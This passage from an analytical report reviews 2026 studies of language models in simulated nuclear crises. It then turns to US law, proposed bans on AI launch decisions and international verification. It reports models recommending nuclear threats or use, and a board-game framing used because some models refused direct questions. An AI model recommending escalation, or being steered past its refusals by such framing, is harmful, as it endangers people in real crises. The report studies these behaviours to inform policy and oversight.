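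Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. The results therefore show how the models behave when they have reason to think nobody can be hurt. An official using one of these models in a real crisis might get a refusal, unless the prompt hid what the decision was about.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models about 151 situations involving real countries. Specialists wrote the situations, half of which were crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. The five choices in a crisis were to do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The team varied the countries and wording and ran each prompt five times,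 collecting about 380,000 answers.

In the simulated crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

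The models were also inconsistent. All five runs of a prompt gave the same answer in only 43% of the escalation cases, although the runs differed only in the order of the choices and the model's randomness. Jensen and colleagues say that there is no correct answer to grade against, so a low rate of nuclear threats does not make a model a good adviser. A model that always recommended doing nothing would have had a rate of zero.

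All three of the 2026 experiments included GPT-5.2, and each gives a different impression of it:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or above in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Be ahead by a fixed turn | Reached 450 or above in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | Make the last move against a rival that cannot retaliate | Launched in every run |
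| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country on one decision | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

### Where the escalation comes from

Some specialists blame the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public text would learn the threats but not the doubts. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide data about models but little evidence of how people would behave.

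League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that the escalation comes from how the games are set up. The two analysts, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons.

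This is the most useful evidence so far, but it is weak because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of goals and free moves, and propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model to do so. Both explanations could also be true. A model may have learned from strategic writing how a country pursues victory, and may use that knowledge only when instructed to win a game.

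Payne hypothesizes that GPT-5.2 became reluctant to escalate during a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He thinks this training discouraged escalation without ruling it out, so a deadline could overcome the reluctance. He could not test this because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training.

New models may behave differently from older ones. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a February 2026 paper, and by August Touchent was testing Sonnet 4.6. Models from the same company also differ from each other. When launching was the only way to win, Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97% of runs in English, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 10%. An official therefore cannot rely on results published for an older or related model.

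### Advisers and automatic systems

Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He is more concerned about models that advise strategists. His results are relevant there because military staff usually work towards an objective and a deadline, the two conditions under which models escalated most. An officer who asked a model how to stop an enemy advance by morning might receive more aggressive options than one who asked how the crisis could end. An officer who asked only once would also not see how easily the answer could have been different. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the options, and checking whether the options leave out answers the model would otherwise give.

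None of these experiments measured how much a model's advice changes human decisions, although Rivera and colleagues worried that leaders would rely too much on such advice. A better test would give human teams the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions.

The results have very little bearing on Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, which would match sensor data to pre-selected responses without consulting a language model. This mode could misread the data, but it has no way to reason that war is needed to protect a reputation or beat a deadline. A language model could still influence the system if staff used one to write the attack scenarios or recommend responses during the president's peacetime exercise. An aggressive recommendation could then become part of the plan, though officials would have weeks to question it before anyone switched the system on.

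## What American law and international commitments forbid

American officials have often promised that a person will make any decision to launch nuclear weapons. By mid-November 2026, Congress had endorsed that principle in a statement of policy, and a Senate committee had approved a ban on AI launch decisions, but the ban was not yet law. The wording of these texts differs, and some would prohibit Lowther and McGiffin's system more clearly than others.

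### Existing policies

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out the Biden administration's nuclear policy, contains the broadest commitment. It says the United States will keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Automatic mode would break this commitment, because algorithms alone would conclude that an attack was under way. General Cotton repeated the wording to Congress in March 2025, after the change of administration. But a posture review binds officials only while the president wants it to, and a new president can replace it without asking Congress.

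In July 2024 Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), that would have established in law an American policy of involving a person both in preparing the information for a president's nuclear decision and in carrying that decision out.

Congress used narrower wording in Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the annual defence policy law. The section, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It seeks to protect the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It also supports using AI in early-warning networks and planning, provided this does not make the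 most important weapons easier to compromise.

Section 1638 therefore requires people to carry out the president's decision but does not require them to check the information behind it. The text does not settle whether a dead hand could use software to authorise a strike and send the order to missile crews. The better reading is that it could not, because the principle is meant to protect a decision the president has made about the attack, and a crew checking the codes on a computer's order does not supply one. A defender of such a system could still argue that the two officers turning their keys in each control post would be taking a positive human action.

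Section 1638 also does not carry a penalty, cut off money or assign any official to enforce it. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section keeps final authorisation firmly under human control. That fairly describes what Congress wanted, but the section's wording, "should not", is weaker than a prohibition.

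The act for fiscal 2026 seems to have added little. LawAI, a legal research group, lists the act's five most notable AI provisions, and none of them concerns nuclear launch. They include a committee to study future AI and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, covers autonomous weapons in general and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group ARI complained to the armed services committees that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

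A dead hand might also be exempt from the stricter parts of the directive. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may determine when to fire. In automatic mode, the president would have approved every target beforehand and left the timing to the system, so a Pentagon lawyer could classify it as semi-autonomous.

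### The ban before Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would bar autonomy and AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described this as essentially a ban on using the technology to launch nuclear weapons. The committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Two senior Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced that bill two days before the committee finished.

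The nuclear ban in the Coons-Reed bill applies to "autonomy" as well as AI, so engineers could not avoid it by replacing machine learning with fixed rules. The bill exempts several kinds of system from its general requirements, including systems that are not weapons, but not from the nuclear ban. But the ban covers only use, so the Pentagon could still study a dead hand, build one and test it in exercises. The ban also applies "except as may be provided in another statute", so a later law could permit such use.

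The bill binds the Secretary of Defense but does not mention the president, who has sole authority over a launch. The Pentagon would have to build and run the system, so a ban on the secretary would stop it in peacetime. If a president ordered the secretary to switch on an existing system in a crisis, he might claim that Congress cannot tell a commander in chief how to direct his forces. A court would be unlikely to rule on that claim before the crisis ended.

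In an earlier bill, Markey, Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and Republican Representative Ken Buck proposed in 2023 to deny federal funds for using an autonomous system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon. Congress did not pass it. A funding ban is easier to enforce than a general rule of conduct because officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has withheld can be prosecuted.

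Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, goes further than the committee. It would forbid the Pentagon from using AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or to carry out a launch or detonation. This would probably rule out the adaptive targeting that Saltini and colleagues expect. It might also rule out software that reroutes a launch order around a damaged link, since delivering the order is part of carrying out a launch.

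The Gillibrand bill, however, is inconsistent about AI for nuclear targeting and launch. One section lists it among "high-consequence" uses, which a senior official may approve in writing after tests and a legal review, but a later section bans it outright. The ban presumably prevails, but an official who wanted to proceed could cite the approval procedure as evidence that Congress expected exceptions. The nuclear ban also mentions only AI. A launch system built entirely from fixed rules might still violate the bill's separate ban on autonomous weapons, whose definition does not depend on AI, unless the Pentagon classed the system as semi-autonomous.

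None of these 2026 proposals was law by 17 November, when *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, summarised the negotiations. The Senate committee had approved its version, Senate Bill 4784, by 18 votes to 9, but in July supporters failed to get enough votes to open debate on it. The House passed a separate bill that month by 216 to 212. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, which Senator Tim Kaine expected to be settled together with the defence spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

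Negotiators could still drop or reword the nuclear ban, though Greenberg Traurig does not list it among the main unresolved differences. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The ban would have a good chance of returning, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

### Three systems under the proposed wording

The phrase "decision to initiate" is clear in simple cases. The committee's text would forbid an AI system from deciding on its own that the United States should launch and then sending the order, but it would not forbid one from alerting an officer that it had detected a missile. Automatic mode falls between these cases because people and software each make part of the decision.

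In the earlier example, a president chose his responses two years ago, switched the system to automatic last night, and today ten missiles rise from the Atlantic. A lawyer defending the system could say that the president decided to launch when he chose the responses or switched the system to automatic, and that the software only carried out his decision. Lowther and McGiffin take this view when they write that their approach gives AI no authority to decide. A critic would say that nobody decided to launch until the algorithms all indicated that an attack was under way.

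The critic's reading is better. The president's two earlier choices would have launched nothing if the ocean had stayed quiet, so neither initiated this launch. Under the defender's reading, the ban would also forbid almost nothing, since somebody always chooses a machine's settings and turns it on. But the defender's reading is not absurd, and the first lawyers to choose between the two would work for the administration that wanted the system.

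Manual mode would be legal under the committee's text because the president gives the order, even if he had two minutes, one screen and no independent way to check the warning. Banning machine decisions does not ensure that a person has the time or evidence to decide well.

Someone could read the ban more broadly. The Coons-Reed bill forbids using AI "for" the decision, and a warning program arguably serves that purpose. The ban would then cover manual mode and perhaps the missile-warning software that the Space Force already uses. Congress probably did not mean that, since section 1638 expressly supports using AI in early warning.

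A tool that only assesses an attack is therefore legal under all of these texts, provided that people check its output where the 2022 review requires it. The Coons-Reed bill might subject such a tool to review before the Pentagon fielded it, although the exemption for systems that are not weapons makes this uncertain. Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". An existing approval could therefore cover an update to warning software that would not have passed its own review. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work as expected, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

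| Text | Legal force | Automatic mode | Manual mode | Assessment tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Policy that a president can replace | Forbidden | Allowed if people check the warning | Allowed if people check its output |
| Section 1638 | Statement of policy without a penalty | Contrary to the principle, on the better reading | Allowed | Encouraged, with care |
| Senate committee's text | Not yet law | Forbidden, on the better reading | Allowed | Allowed |
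| Gillibrand bill | Not yet law | Forbidden if AI picks the response, and possibly without AI | Doubtful if AI picks the response to show the president | Allowed |

The Gillibrand bill treats manual mode differently because each pre-selected response has its own targets. If AI picks the response that best fits the attack, it has in effect selected targets, even though the president may reject them.

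An American copy of Perimeter might be legal under the committee's text, which does not cover machines that only pass launch authority to a crew. In Yarynich's account, Perimeter works this way, and the launch decision is never left to machines. The 2022 review would still require a person to confirm the attack and the leaders' silence before launch authority passed to the crew.

Congress could close both gaps by regulating what a human must do instead of what a machine may do. A law might forbid launching any nuclear weapon unless an authorised person has learned of the particular attack and then ordered the response, and forbid any machine from giving anyone the authority to order it. This would plainly rule out automatic mode but allow manual mode, as well as an order that a president gave during an attack for forces to carry out later. Supporters of a dead hand would object that an enemy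 could learn from such a law exactly whom to kill. That is a real drawback, though an enemy can already learn most of this from the rule of sole authority.

### What other governments have promised

The best-known international commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never before joined the United States in such a statement, and neither government gave up anything it was known to want by making it. Section 1638, which Congress was then completing, was in line with that position, as Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) noted.

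The statement is not a treaty, defines no terms, and has no means of enforcement. Biden left office two months later. Like the Senate text, the statement is ambiguous, because a Chinese or American leader who turned on an automatic response could say that doing so was an exercise of human control.

Britain and France had already gone further on paper. In a joint document for the 2022 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, they and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain separately promised that year to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, however it used AI. Its letters of last resort are compatible with both promises, because a submarine commander has to establish that the government is gone and then act on the letter.

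Russia is not known to have made a similar pledge. Its published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but that would not rule out Perimeter, since the leadership has to activate it. A Russian promise to keep humans in control of launch might therefore change nothing in practice. Russia could honestly make that promise if Yarynich is right about the bunker crew, but under Blair's 1993 account it could do so only by counting activation as the human decision.

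Wider international bodies can add pressure but cannot impose a binding ban. The UN General Assembly took up AI in nuclear command in 2025, but its resolutions on weapons are recommendations. Members of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty held another review conference in 2026, but these conferences do not amend the treaty, which has no rules on how a nuclear state commands its forces.

Direct talks between the nuclear powers are more likely to produce a precise rule. Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. In November the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published an expert's reaction to the first summit of the United States, Russia and China. Negotiators in either setting could first close the gap in the Biden-Xi statement by agreeing that a choice made before an attack does not count as human control over the response to it. They could also ask Russia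 to join. This narrow promise would still let each country use AI in warning and planning, which all three probably want to do.

### What one country could show another

Other governments would still have to decide whether to believe the promise. Arms inspectors can count missiles and measure silos, but a launch system can look the same from outside whether or not it needs a person. Perimeter's 1984 test flights, for example, could not have shown American trackers whether a person had released the order.

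A government could invite inspectors to watch a launch drill and show them that nothing happens until two officers turn their keys. The drill would reveal little that other countries don't already know, but it would prove only that one control post needs people, and a dead hand is designed to go around the normal chain of command. If a country had 40 command sites and had hidden an automatic bypass at one of them, inspectors who visited ten at random would have a 25% chance of choosing the right one. After four such inspections, the chance of having found the bypass would be about 68% (1 − 0.75⁴), if the host had not moved it and the inspectors recognised it.

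Inspecting the software would be harder, since no government is likely to hand over the code. A government could instead share a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that is calculated from the program and changes if anyone alters a line of it. Inspectors could check a year later that the fingerprint was the same. They would then know that the program had not changed, but not what it did or whether the real system ran it.

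The physical separation of warning and launch systems that Klare and Liang recommend is easier to demonstrate. A host country could let inspectors see the room where a person carries the result from one system to the other and confirm that no cable joins them, without revealing what either system contains. A country could still cheat by using radio links or connections elsewhere, but it would have to build and hide them.

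In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. The agreement was a friendly gesture with almost no military effect, because neither side could check the other's computers and crews could have restored the targets within minutes. An unverified promise about automation could end up the same way. A more encouraging precedent came over the New Year of 2000, when both governments feared that the change of date would confuse their computers. Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado and watched processed American warning data, without needing access to the sensors or the launch system. Such an arrangement can help a government with poor satellites recognise a false alarm, which gives it less reason to want a dead hand, though it cannot prove that a country doesn't have one.

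Governments' reluctance to admit inspectors may be a bigger obstacle than the technical difficulty of inspection. The United States has good reason to open a control post to visitors, because it gains from convincing others that its forces will not fire by mistake. A government that fears a strike on its leadership may prefer to leave its enemies uncertain about how its system works. Russia has done so with Perimeter for years, and it would lose part of that advantage if inspectors confirmed that a crew makes the last decision.
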